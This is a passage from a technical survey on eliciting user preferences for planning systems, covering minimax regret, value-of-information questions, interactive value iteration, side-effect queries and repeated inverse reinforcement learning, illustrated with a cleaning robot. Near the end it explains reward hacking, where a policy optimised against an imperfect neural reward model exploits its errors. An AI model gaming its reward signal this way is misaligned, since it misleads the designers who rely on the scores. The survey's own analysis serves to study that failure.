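Without any answers, the robot follows policy B, which is worth 3 minutes on average. Suppose it asks whether *w* is at least 1. After a no, the mean weight is 0.5, and A and B are both worth 5. After a yes, the mean is 1.5 and C is best, at 2. The average is 3.5, so the expected gain from asking is 0.5 minutes. If the robot instead asks whether *w* is at least 0.8, a no has probability 0.4 and leads to A, worth 6, and a yes has probability 0.6 and leads to C, worth 2. The average is 3.6, a gain of 0.6 minutes.

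No other threshold has a higher expected gain. After the answer, the robot will follow either A or C, which are equally good at exactly 0.8, so splitting users there gives each of them the better of the two. Asking "Would you prefer A or C?" would split them at the same point. In *Towards Long-term Preference Elicitation*, Viappiani (2026) describes a general link from earlier work with Boutilier. When answers are exact, the best options to offer as a menu also make the best comparison question.

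The best question can change if the user makes mistakes. Suppose each answer is wrong 10 percent of the time. After a no to "Is *w* at least 0.8?", the robot would now follow policy B instead of A, because A is so bad for a user whose true weight is high. The question's expected gain falls to 0.19 minutes. Asking about 1 now has an expected gain of 0.30 minutes, and asking about 1.25, where B and C are equally good, has an expected gain of 0.35.

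To decide whether a question is worth asking at all, the system has to subtract the burden of asking from the expected value of the answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) does this. It notes that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the system's beliefs, what it may do, or the value of its later actions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar calculation for an assistant that can either ask or act, and accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a wrong action.

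### Reducing minimax regret

A system without a prior can judge a question by how low the minimax regret will be after the least helpful answer:

score(*q*) = max_*y* MMR(𝓡_*y*)

where 𝓡_*y* is the feasible reward set after answer *y* and MMR is its minimax regret. Lower is better. For the robot, the minimax regret starts at 3 minutes. If it asks whether *w* is at least 1 and the user says no, A and B both still have a maximum regret of 3, so the answer hasn't improved the guarantee at all. Asking about 0.8 reduces it to 1.8 after either answer.

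| Question | Longest interval left | Information gain | Expected gain | Minimax regret after no | Minimax regret after yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is *w* at least 1? | 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Is *w* at least 0.8? | 1.2 | 0.97 bits | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Asking about the threshold of 1 is better by the two measures that don't depend on the policies, and asking about 0.8 is better by the two that do. If the robot can randomise each day, the highest minimax regret after an answer is 1.5 for the threshold of 1 and about 1.1 for 0.8, so 0.8 is still better by that measure.

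Computing this score for every possible question is slow. In the problem with two computer servers, each minimax-regret calculation took up to three seconds. Scoring one bound question for each of the 900 rewards, with two possible answers, could take an hour and a half. Regan and Boutilier therefore use a shortcut, the current-solution heuristic. Computing minimax regret already produces two policies: the regret-minimising policy *f*, and the rival *g* that beats it by the most under the worst reward function. The heuristic asks about the reward with the highest

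max{*f*(*s*, *a*), *g*(*s*, *a*)} · Δ(*s*, *a*)

and again uses the midpoint as the threshold. A reward scores highly only if the system knows it imprecisely and at least one of the two policies often collects it. Suppose the robot's user might value a clean attic at anything from 0 to 5 minutes, but policies A, B and C never go there. Gap-halving would ask about the attic first, because 5 is the largest gap. The current-solution heuristic gives the attic a score of zero and asks about noise. It doesn't optimise the threshold, however, so it would ask whether *w* is at least 1, not 0.8.

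A weakness of this formula is that it uses the larger of *f* and *g*, while regret depends on their difference. If both policies visit a state equally often, its reward cancels out of *r*·(*g* − *f*), and learning it can't reduce the regret of *f* relative to *g*. Braziunas and Boutilier's version for choosing between products instead scores a bound question at roughly the difference times half the gap, which estimates how much the answer could reduce the current worst loss. They also score comparisons between two unknown values. If an answer would rule out the current worst case, the score is the estimated fall in regret when the worst case moves to the boundary where the two values are equal.

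The test used a car-rental problem with 378 unknown utility values and about 61 billion possible configurations. For all but one of the strategies, minimax regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The exception used only comparisons of a few attributes at a time, which worked well for about ten questions and then fell behind. Minimax regret reached zero only with strategies that included some questions about complete outcomes.

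### Experiments with simulated users

In 2009, Regan and Boutilier tested their rules on the 20 random MDPs that they used to compare minimax regret with maximin. Each MDP had 50 unknown rewards, each with its own random bounds. A simulated user answered questions according to a true reward function hidden from the system. They combined two ways of choosing the policy, minimax regret and maximin, with two ways of choosing questions, the current-solution heuristic and gap-halving.

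With minimax-regret policies and current-solution questions, maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or less than two per reward. This proved the policy optimal while 67.8 percent of the total length of the reward intervals remained. Gap-halving left only 15.6 percent of the length but reduced regret more slowly. Of the 1,000 rewards in the 20 MDPs, the current-solution heuristic selected no questions about most and up to eight about a few. Eight halvings reduce an interval to 1/256 of its original width, so a few intervals became very narrow while most kept their original width.

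The system had a near-optimal policy, measured by the true reward function, after fewer than 50 questions. But it had no access to that function, so it had to ask many more questions just to rule out a large loss.

After the first few questions, the combination of minimax regret and current-solution questions also produced policies with a higher worst-case value than either maximin procedure, even though maximin optimises worst-case value. A theorem of Vayanos and colleagues suggests why. If the system can mix its options freely, as it can mix the policies of an MDP, no questions can improve the maximin guarantee in the worst case, because the user may always give the answers that the least favourable reward function implies. That function then stays in the feasible set, and the best value under it equals the guarantee that the system had before asking. The robot's guarantee, for example,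 stays at 2 minutes if the user answers as someone with *w* = 2 would. Maximin therefore gives little guidance about what to ask. The argument doesn't apply to regret, because a question can reduce regret whatever the user answers.

The second test was the problem with two computer servers, which has 900 state-action pairs. Here a server answers the questions instead of a person, and it must run a lengthy optimisation and simulation to report how useful a given allocation is. Maximum regret and true regret both fell almost to zero after 200 questions. On average, the questions covered only 106.5 different pairs, or 12 percent, whereas the same heuristic covered 68 percent with maximin policies.

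These results are strong evidence that a system should ask about the rewards that matter to good policies, but weaker evidence about how many questions a real user would have to answer, because the simulated users never made mistakes. Few people would be willing to answer 100 standard gambles, and fewer would answer them all correctly. A system can ask fewer questions if the reward has fewer unknowns. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) developed heuristics for rewards that are sums of separate attributes, and tested them on computing resources and assistive technology.

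### Planning the whole conversation

All these rules judge a question without planning the ones that will follow it. Boutilier instead treats the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision maker cannot see the state and has to infer it from signals. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes, and the signals are the user's answers, which are wrong with known probabilities. At each step, the system either asks a question *q* at a cost *c*(*q*) or makes its decision, which ends the process. (A system can also ask questions while planning or acting, but this model puts them all before the decision.) If the decision is a choice of policy, the value of having the posterior *P* is

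*W*(*P*) = max{ max_*f* *r̄*·*f*, max_*q* [−*c*(*q*) + γ Σ_*y* Pr(*y*) · *W*(*P*_*y*)] }

The first expression is the value of choosing a policy now, and the second is the value of asking the best question and continuing optimally after the answer. The equation therefore also determines when to stop asking, which is when the first value is at least as large as the second.

Boutilier illustrates the difference with seven outcomes. A safe decision always produces the seventh, which the user values at about 0.75. The other six form a ring, and each of six risky decisions produces one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. The user values one neighbouring pair at about 0.95 and the other four outcomes at about 0.05, but the system has no information about which pair it is. If the system asks whether the first outcome is valuable, a yes leaves two possible pairs, and the best risky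 decision is then worth 0.725 on average, which is still less than the safe one. A no leaves four pairs and makes the risky decisions look even worse. Since no single answer can change the decision, every question has an expected value of information of zero, and a system that looks one step ahead asks nothing. Yet with exact answers, two or three questions always identify the right pair and raise the value from 0.75 to 0.95. Boutilier deducts only 0.02 per question, so they are clearly worth asking.

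Scoring questions by the minimax regret that remains after the least helpful answer has the same weakness. Every possible first question has an answer that leaves the safe decision's maximum regret unchanged at 0.3. The current-solution heuristic would still ask about the risky outcomes, because a question can score well even if the next answer doesn't reduce regret.

Looking ahead can also change the order of questions that do have immediate value. If the robot first asks about 0.8, a second question always identifies the best policy. After a no, it asks whether *w* is at least 0.5, and after a yes, whether *w* is at least 1.25. If the robot first asks about 1.25, a yes is enough, because C is best for all higher weights. Suppose each question takes 0.2 minutes of the user's time and there is no discounting. The last column of the table shows the expected gain, after subtracting that time,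 if the robot asks a second question whenever that is worthwhile.

| First question | Expected gain from this question alone | Average number of questions | Net gain from the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is *w* at least 0.5? | 0.375 | 1.75 | 0.588 |
| Is *w* at least 0.8? | 0.600 | 2 | 0.538 |
| Is *w* at least 1? | 0.500 | 1.5 | 0.575 |
| Is *w* at least 1.25? | 0.563 | 1.625 | 0.613 |

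Asking about 0.8 is the best single question but the worst of these four ways to start a conversation.

For larger problems, finding the best plan is difficult because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and thresholds. In advance, Boutilier's program approximated the value of asking each type of question, so that it could choose one within hundredths of a second during the session with the user. This preparation took more than three hours for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. The program usually asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, which Boutilier attributes to the crude approximation.

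Another possible cause is that the method values a question under a mixture of beliefs as the average of the question's values under the separate beliefs. This average is too high, because it lets the system choose a different policy for each belief without knowing which one is right. If *w* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the best policies for the two weights are worth 6 minutes on average, but a robot that can't tell the weights apart can do no better than B, which is worth 3.

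### Fixing the questions in advance

Some studies can't adapt their questions, because they use paper questionnaires or need to compare answers across participants. This makes measurements of a single weight much less precise. Eight thresholds fixed in advance divide the interval into nine parts, whereas eight adaptive questions can divide it into 256. Fixing the questions matters much less when the goal is only to choose among the robot's three policies. Asking every user about 0.5 and 1.25 always identifies the best policy, and adapting would only spare some users the second question.

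Vayanos and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive questioning when the aim is a good recommendation. They chose each fixed set of questions to maximise the utility that the system can guarantee if the user's answers are as unhelpful as possible. In the adaptive version, the system chooses each question as though it were the last. The table gives averages over random test problems, on a scale where 0 is the guarantee with no questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge of the user's utility.

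| Number of questions | Fixed, random | Fixed, optimised | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The advantage of adapting is probably smaller than it looks, because the figures for fixed questions are guarantees against every possible set of answers, while those for adaptive questions are the lowest among 50 simulated users, who may not include the worst case. Choosing the questions well still clearly matters, since one optimised question achieved more than ten random ones. Optimising ten fixed questions took more than two hours, while each adaptive question took less than a second.

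The adaptive method also guaranteed much more than four earlier methods, most of which choose questions to shrink the set of possible weights. After ten questions, the earlier methods' lowest guarantees were between 0.25 and 0.50. But the best of them recommended slightly better options according to the simulated users' true preferences, with an average rank of 4.0 compared with 4.3. Questions chosen to shrink the set could therefore lead to good recommendations even when the system couldn't prove they were good.

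The right questions also depend on the rule for choosing a policy. On another set of random problems, questions and recommendations optimised for guaranteed utility left a maximum regret of 0.58 on a similar scale, while those optimised to minimise regret left 0.53. Vayanos and colleagues used historical data on homelessness services to generate 25 housing policies described by 17 attributes. When simulated users answered consistently, seven adaptive questions chosen to minimise regret were always enough to find the best policy.

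### When to stop

The system can stop asking questions when the feasible set is small, as in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026). In the cutting-plane phase of Zilberstein and colleagues' method, it can stop once no two remaining weight vectors are more than ε apart. If the answers are accurate to within the assumed margin, the estimated weights are then within ε of the true ones. The estimated value of any outcome whose feature vector has length 1 is also within ε of its true value. This holds even for outcomes that no current policy can achieve, so the guarantee remains useful when the available policies change.

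Another option is to stop when maximum regret falls below a tolerance. If the robot's designer tolerates a loss of 2 minutes, the robot can stop after asking about 0.8, because no user can then lose more than 1.8 minutes. If maximum regret is zero, the policy is provably optimal. This rule bounds the loss from the chosen policy but doesn't identify the weights, so it guarantees little about policies that don't exist yet. It also assumes that the true reward function is still in the set. Like the cutting-plane rule, it doesn't limit the number of questions in advance.

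Zilberstein and colleagues calculate how low regret must be to guarantee accurate weights too. Suppose the menu contains every outcome with non-negative features and length 1, and scale the weights to length 1 as well. If *û* is the estimate and *u* the true vector, the regret of choosing the outcome that is best for *û* is

1 − *û*·*u* = ½ · |*û* − *u*|²

A weight error of at most 0.05 therefore requires a maximum regret of at most 0.00125. In the paper's simulations, a minimax-regret method with this stricter goal needed more questions than the paper's own method, but the goal was harder to meet than finding one good policy.

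A system that maintains a posterior can stop asking questions when its expected regret, which Viappiani calls the expected loss, is low enough. Chajewska and colleagues used this rule for prenatal diagnosis. The rule limits only the average regret. For example, before any questions, policy B has an expected regret of 0.94 minutes, but a user with a weight of 0 or 2 would lose 3 minutes. The average is also only as reliable as the prior and the error model.

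A system can instead stop when no question's expected gain exceeds the burden of asking it. This test only establishes that no single further question is worth asking, and in the example with seven outcomes, it would stop the system before the first one. Expected regret provides a safer test. Even perfect knowledge of the reward function can't raise the expected value by more than the current expected regret, so if every question's burden exceeds that regret, no sequence of questions is worth asking. The designer must measure burdens and gains over the same period, since the user answers a question once but may benefit from a better policy every day.

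In practice, systems also need a limit on the number of questions. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) simulated a rule that stops when a bound calculated from the posterior is low enough. Depending on the scenario, the rule stopped between 28 and 70 percent of runs, and the rest reached the limit. The rule saved an average of 8 to 24 percent of all comparisons. A system that stops at its limit has no certificate, but it can still report the remaining regret.

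The stopping rule should also reflect how long the answers must remain useful. Viappiani suggests averaging the expected loss over the sets of options that may be available later. If *w* is known to be between 0.5 and 1.25, the robot's expected regret is zero as long as it can follow B. But suppose a fault makes B unavailable on 10 percent of days. On those days the robot would choose C over A, with an expected regret of 0.6 minutes if the remaining weights are equally likely. The average over all days is 0.06 minutes, or about 22 minutes a year, and asking whether *w* is at least 0.8 would eliminate it.

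## Asking while planning or acting

If a system asked the user all its questions before planning, many of the answers would go unused because they would concern choices that planning rules out. The cleaning robot, for example, doesn't need an answer about an attic it never visits. Recomputing the policy after each answer avoids some of these unnecessary questions. A system can also ask during planning, when it has to compare two partial plans, or while it is acting.

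### Interactive value iteration

Value iteration is a standard way of solving an MDP with a known reward function. It starts by giving every state a value of 0 and then repeatedly updates all the values:

*v*_new(*s*) = max_*a* [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ_*s*′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *v*_old(*s*′)]

After *t* rounds, the value of a state is the highest expected reward that the system can obtain from it over *t* steps. The values converge as *t* grows.

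*Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) adapts this method to problems where only the order of the possible rewards is known, *r*₁ < *r*₂ < … < *r*ₖ, and the system can ask a tutor to compare sequences of them. The system replaces each value with a list of expected discounted counts, one for each reward, like the counts Weng used to describe histories. It can add and discount these counts without any information about what the rewards are worth. It needs that information only when it takes the maximum over actions, so only that step can lead to a question.

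To decide whether the counts *N* are at least as good as the counts *N*′, the system goes through up to three steps:

1. It checks the order. If *N* contains at least as many rewards of level *j* or better as *N*′ does, for every *j*, then *N* is at least as good.
2. It uses a linear program to find the lowest value of Σᵢ (*N*ᵢ − *N*′ᵢ) · *r*ᵢ over the feasible polytope. If this is not negative, *N* is at least as good for every feasible reward function. The system also runs both checks with *N* and *N*′ exchanged.
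3. If neither check settles the matter, it asks the tutor and adds the answer to the polytope as a new inequality.

Weng's earlier two-state example shows how few questions this can take. Action *a* keeps earning the small reward, an unknown *x* between 0 and 1. Action *b* earns the big reward, 1, but may lead to a state that earns nothing.

In the first round, *b* wins because the big reward is better. In the second round, *a* is worth *x* + 0.5 and *b* is worth 1.25, so the system has to ask whether *x* is at least 0.75. If the user says no, *b* wins every later round without another question, because the later thresholds all lie close to 0.8. If the user says yes, the system has to ask in the third round whether *x* is at least 0.8, and either answer settles the remaining rounds.

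A user with *x* = 0.9 answers both questions, although the second alone would have been enough. The first arises only because value iteration has to find the best two-step plan before it can find the best endless one.

Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions needed to find an optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, though this could still be more than a person would tolerate. The tutor must also be available throughout the computation and willing to compare fractional amounts, such as 1.25 big rewards with half a big one and a small one.

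The polytope method also requires a tutor who never makes a mistake, as Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier point out in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*. They replace the polytope with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the answers so far. The system refits the model to random resamples of those answers to see how much its predictions vary, and asks the tutor only when it can't confidently predict which option the tutor would prefer. It also learns the effects of its actions by trying them.

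In tests on random MDPs, this lowered value by less than 1 percent compared with learning from the true rewards. But the tutor had to settle between 8 and 20 percent of the comparisons. The system made at least one comparison in each of its 100,000 steps, so a real tutor would have faced thousands of questions.

### Postponing a comparison

A planner can often avoid a question by comparing more actions first. The original interactive value iteration asks as soon as it can't determine which of two actions is better. That question is unnecessary if a third action turns out to be better than both for every feasible reward function. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) therefore has the system list all the actions in a state and discard the inferior ones before it asks anything.

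They also have the system collect the open questions from all states and first ask the one that divides a random sample of feasible reward functions most evenly, since the answer may settle other questions. The system tolerates small errors in early rounds, treating an action as inferior if it could be better by at most *e*^−*t* in round *t*. This tolerance soon becomes negligible, so early errors slow the computation but don't spoil the final policy.

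The table shows the average number of questions over 20 runs, and each row adds one change to the row above. The problems are versions of the earlier ones with two computer servers and with prompts for people with dementia.

| Method | Two servers | Dementia prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 189 | 170 |
| Waiting for all actions in a state | 109 | 115 |
| Asking the most informative question first | 87 | 78 |
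| Tolerating small early errors | 66 | 71 |

Gilbert and colleagues found that the number of questions in random MDPs depended much more on the number of different rewards than on the number of states. When the system waited three rounds before asking, it needed only about 25 questions in random MDPs with 50 states and ten different rewards. While it waits, however, it must keep every plan that might still be best, and the number of such plans can grow very quickly.

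### Pruning a decision tree from the leaves

Benabbou and Perny (2017), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, study this explosion in decision trees. A decision tree branches at decisions and at chance events, and each path ends in an outcome, so a complete plan is a lottery over outcomes. The system has the probabilities but not the user's utility for each outcome.

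Without asking anything, the system can start at the last decisions and discard every partial plan that is not best for any feasible utility function. It then combines the surviving plans at the chance events, moves up to the next decisions and prunes again. A partial plan with lottery ℓ₀ can go if

min_*u* max_ℓ (*E*_ℓ[*u*] − *E*_ℓ₀[*u*]) > 0

where ℓ ranges over the lotteries of its rivals at the same decision. This pruning avoids the error of a step-by-step adversary because each comparison uses one utility function throughout. Whatever the user's utility function is, some rival beats the discarded part, and substituting that rival improves any complete plan that contains it.

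Pruning alone may not be enough. Suppose each decision has two options and each option leads to a chance event with two results. A plan specifies an option and what to do after either result, so adding a decision at the top turns *n* plans into 2*n*². One decision gives 2 plans, two give 8, three give 128 and four give 32,768. With *d* decisions on each path, the number grows in proportion to 2^(2^*d*), and Benabbou and Perny show that all these plans can be possibly optimal.

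At each decision, interactive backward induction asks questions until the minimax regret among the remaining partial plans is at most δ/η, where δ is the total loss the designer will tolerate and η is the largest number of decisions on any path. It then keeps the plan with the smallest maximum regret and moves up to the preceding decision.

The final plan's loss compared with the best plan can't exceed δ, because each path has at most η decisions and choosing the wrong option at any of them adds at most δ/η. Chance events don't increase this bound, since the loss at a chance event is an average of the losses below it and so is no larger than the largest of them. Later answers only shrink the feasible set, so they can't invalidate the bound.

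Benabbou and Perny use standard gamble questions because they think users would struggle to compare two partial plans with many possible outcomes. At each decision, the system asks about the outcome whose utility has the widest range of possible values, and the answer halves that range. Once every outcome's utility at that decision is known to within δ/(2η), the minimax regret is low enough to stop asking, so no outcome needs more than about log₂(2η/δ) questions.

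In a tree with nine decisions on each path and 262,144 outcomes, this would still allow about two million questions for δ = 0.1. The system needed an average of 23 in the tests, partly because Benabbou and Perny model utility as a weighted sum of a few smooth, increasing curves. With this model, an answer about one outcome also narrows the range of possible utilities for the others.

The tests compared this method with pruning the whole tree first and asking afterwards. Simulated users answered without error. In the table, δ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best), and the figures are averages over 30 runs.

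| Decisions on each path | Time, asking while pruning | Questions | Time, pruning first | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 seconds | 12.1 | 0.9 seconds | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 seconds | 16.4 | 12 seconds | 8.6 |
| 6 | 1.2 seconds | 19.7 | 12 minutes | 9.4 |
| 7 | 4.3 seconds | 20.4 | Over 5 hours | Unfinished |
| 9 | 65 seconds | 23.0 | Over 5 hours | Unfinished |

Asking during planning made large trees manageable, but it took about twice as many questions in the trees that both methods could solve. A likely reason is that the system must meet a stricter tolerance at every decision, including those on branches it later rejects. If the list of possibly optimal policies is short enough to compute, the system can ask fewer questions by computing it first. Otherwise, the user has to be available while the system plans and answer questions about gambles accurately.

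### Waiting until the answer matters

A system doesn't need a complete plan before it acts. If every possibly optimal policy starts with the same action, the system can take that action and postpone its questions until the policies diverge. By then, random outcomes may have made some of the questions unnecessary.

Suppose the robot knows that *w* is between 0.5 and 1.25, so policy B is best, but there is a 10 percent chance that a closed door will prevent it from following B and leave it to choose between A and C. If all weights in the interval are equally likely, asking whether *w* is at least 0.8 would save 0.6 minutes on average when the door is closed. If a question takes 0.2 minutes of the user's time, asking before a single clean takes longer than the 0.06 minutes it saves on average. Asking only if the door is closed saves the same amount on average but takes an average of only 0.02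 minutes.

To benefit from a later answer, the system must still be able to act on it. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses this with an assistance game, a model in which a person and an assistant share the person's reward function but only the person knows it. The assistant learns the true reward function at a fixed time *t* and can learn nothing about it earlier. It should therefore choose its early actions to maximise

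E[Σ_{*i*<*t*} γ^*i* · *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + γ^*t* · *V*\*_*r*(*s*ₜ)]

where *V*\*_*r*(*s*ₜ) is the value of the best continuation for the reward function *r* from the state reached at time *t*. The first part depends only on the mean reward. The second is high in states from which the assistant can do well under many different reward functions.

Policy A needs a heavy brush from the dock. Suppose *w* has a uniform prior from 0 to 2, and the user is out but will tell the robot the exact weight before it has to choose a policy. Carrying the brush lowers the value of any plan by 0.2 minutes. A robot that ignored the coming answer would plan to follow B and leave the brush behind. It could still choose between B and C after the answer, and that choice is worth 3.56 minutes on average. With the brush, it could choose among all three policies, which is worth 3.94 − 0.2 = 3.74 minutes. So it should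 take the brush, although it will need it only if *w* is below 0.5.

The model assumes that the user is silent until *t* and then truthfully reveals the whole reward function. A real answer usually reveals only one inequality, so the formula tends to overstate the benefit of keeping options open. The user may also be unavailable when the question matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that can search for a solution itself or submit a question to a person who isn't always free. It proves that some optimal policy submits the question after a fixed number of failed searches. The agent may keep searching while it waits, if that is better than doing nothing.

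Interruptions burden users even when they are available to answer. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) discourages the robot from asking repeatedly by using a penalty for interrupting that is high just after a question and then falls to a minimum. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, instead limit the burden by occasionally asking people for a simple comparison between two actions while the robot is operating.

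*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) compares acting with asking for a robot that has to diagnose a failure before repairing it. If a question costs 3 and the robot's diagnosis is right 40 percent of the time, acting has an expected cost of 7.0 and asking 5.4, so the robot should ask. At 80 percent, the expected costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Acting becomes the better choice above 59 percent. If a question costs 6, that threshold falls to 24 percent.

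Actual systems may not respond to penalties in this way. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested seven language models that were told the expected score from consulting an expert. Adding a penalty for waiting increased how often they asked for help by 0.7 to 12 percentage points. The questions were factual, but the result is a good reason to explicitly calculate the value of asking instead of leaving the decision to a model's judgement.

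### Asking about side effects

A system should ask before doing something the user might strongly object to. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers a robot that knows its goal but not everything it is allowed to change on the way. The robot divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must leave alone and those it is unsure about. It treats the uncertain ones as forbidden until the user gives permission. It solves the usual linear program over visit frequencies, with the frequency set to zero in every state where it has changed a forbidden or uncertain feature.

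Many uncertain features never affect the plan. In one example, a robot has to reach a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and other routes require opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. A third box and another door are irrelevant because the robot would not change them whatever the user permitted.

To find the relevant features, the algorithm first computes the best policy when changing any uncertain feature is permitted, and notes which features that policy changes. It then forbids changing combinations of those features and solves again, adding any new features that appear, until it has covered every combination. The number of combinations can double with each relevant feature, but the algorithm can skip many of them. In the example, which has four relevant features, it skips 11 of the 16.

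The robot may then ask the user one question about at most *k* features. Zhang and colleagues choose the features by minimax regret, where regret is now the value lost by asking the chosen question instead of a better one. Suppose the cleaning robot can save 3 minutes without changing anything uncertain, 5 if it opens a door, 8 if it opens the door and moves a box, and 10 if it crosses a rug. It can ask about two features.

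| Features in the question | Worst case for this question | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rug and door | User permits only the door and the box | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Rug and box | User permits only the door and the box | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Door and box | User permits only the rug | 10 − 3 = 7 |

The robot should ask about the rug and the door. Asking about the box without the door is useless, because the robot can't use one permission without the other.

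In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets in random places, the algorithm found questions as good as an exhaustive search did, in less time. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when it had to choose four of ten relevant features. When the robot could ask about nearly all the relevant features, every method did well.

The user must be available once, before the robot physically acts, and must answer truthfully about each feature. Treating silence as a refusal is a sensible default for irreversible damage. But it protects only features the designer included in the model, and it may leave the robot with no permitted way to reach its goal. For that case, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same researchers, presents a method that aims to ask about as few side effects as possible until the robot finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

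### Learning from corrections across tasks

A system that serves the same user repeatedly can also learn from the user's corrections instead of asking questions. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward in each task is the sum of a known part, specific to the task, and an unknown part that stays the same across tasks. For the cleaning robot, the minutes saved are the known part and the user's dislike of noise is the unknown part. The system proposes a policy for each task. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, the user rejects it and demonstrates the best policy.

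The system plans as if the unknown reward function *r* were at the centre *c* of the feasible set. Let *T* be the known task reward, *f* the visit frequencies of the proposed policy and *g* those of the demonstrated one. The system chose *f* because it is best for *T* + *c*, while the user rejected it because *g* is better by more than ε for *T* + *r*:

(*T* + *c*)·(*g* − *f*) ≤ 0 and (*T* + *r*)·(*g* − *f*) > ε

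Subtracting the first from the second cancels the task reward and gives (*r* − *c*)·(*g* − *f*) > ε, which is a cut through the centre of the feasible set. The system encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid and uses the ellipsoid's centre for the next task.

Each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid by at least a fixed proportion, but no cut removes reward functions within ε/2 of the true one. The number of mistakes is therefore at most on the order of *d*²·log(*d*/ε) for *d* unknown weights, however many tasks there are. Amin and colleagues also prove that a worst-case choice of tasks can make any method err on the order of *d*·log(1/ε) times.

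With one weight, the ellipsoid is an interval. Suppose that the robot's user tolerates a loss of half a minute and that no policy makes more than 10 units of noise. A mistake is possible only if the robot's estimate of *w* is off by more than 0.05. The interval starts with a width of 2 and each mistake halves it, so five corrections are enough for any sequence of flats and cleaning policies. With six weights and ε = 0.01, the proof guarantees only that the robot makes at most about 580 mistakes.

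The system may never learn the reward function exactly. If the same task repeats, it can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes, even though many reward functions still fit. If it can design the tasks, it can learn the rewards to within ε from on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. Each demonstration then shows, for every state at once, whether the reward is above or below a chosen bound. This reduces the number of demonstrations but not necessarily the user's effort, since the user still has to decide what to do in every state.

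Counting only mistakes underestimates the time corrections take, because the user has to review every proposed policy, recognise when it loses more than ε, and demonstrate an optimal one when it does. Amin and colleagues argue that a loss the user fails to notice shouldn't count as a mistake, which is reasonable for noise but not for hidden damage.

In a more practical version, the user watches the robot act and takes over at the first clearly bad action. The user's demonstration has to start from that state, because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach it. A single trajectory also depends partly on chance, so the system combines many corrections before each cut, which raises the limit on the number of mistakes by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

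An assistant can also learn by watching what the user does, without reviews or questions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies repeated interactions in which the user sees something about the situation that the assistant can't, and the assistant sees only the user's actions. It gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting, judged by how far the pair's total utility falls short of what the best joint policies would have achieved.

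## Uncertainty in neural reward models

The methods so far assume that the reward function has a manageable number of unknowns, such as one weight for each feature. Nobody has a list of features that captures what makes a chatbot's answer good or a robot's movement natural. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, designers therefore train a neural network, the reward model, to score each response to a prompt or each stretch of behaviour. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the differences between its scores predict people's comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The designers then train a policy to produce responses or behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

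In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of behaviour. They fitted several networks to resampled versions of the answers and averaged the networks' predictions. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), they chose the clips on which those predictions varied most.

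### What a single fitted model hides

Each answer still gives an inequality, but the score is not a linear function of the network's parameters, so the inequalities no longer define a polytope whose corners can be checked. Nobody can list all the networks that fit the answers, and training returns only one of them. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the single score from that network contains no information about uncertainty.

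Neural networks that fit the same comparisons can disagree widely. When the robot's user answers a question about noise in one flat, the answer narrows the possible values of *w* for every flat. But a flexible network can predict every comparison correctly and still assign a very inaccurate reward to a response unlike any that people compared.

Optimising the policy makes such errors matter more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the result, known as reward hacking, as decision-making under a misspecified model. Even choosing from a fixed list has this effect. Suppose a reward model scores cleaning plans with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the robot follows the plan with the highest score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that if the errors have thin tails, like those of a normal distribution,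 the chosen plan's score is too high by an average of at most

σ · √(2 · ln *K*)

where σ is the standard deviation and *K* is the number of plans. The limit is 1.2 minutes for two plans, 2.6 for 32 and 3.7 for 1,000. The reward model is equally accurate in all three cases, but a wider search finds larger errors. Training a policy can be worse, because it also changes which responses the policy produces, and the errors on the new responses may be larger.

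### Ensembles

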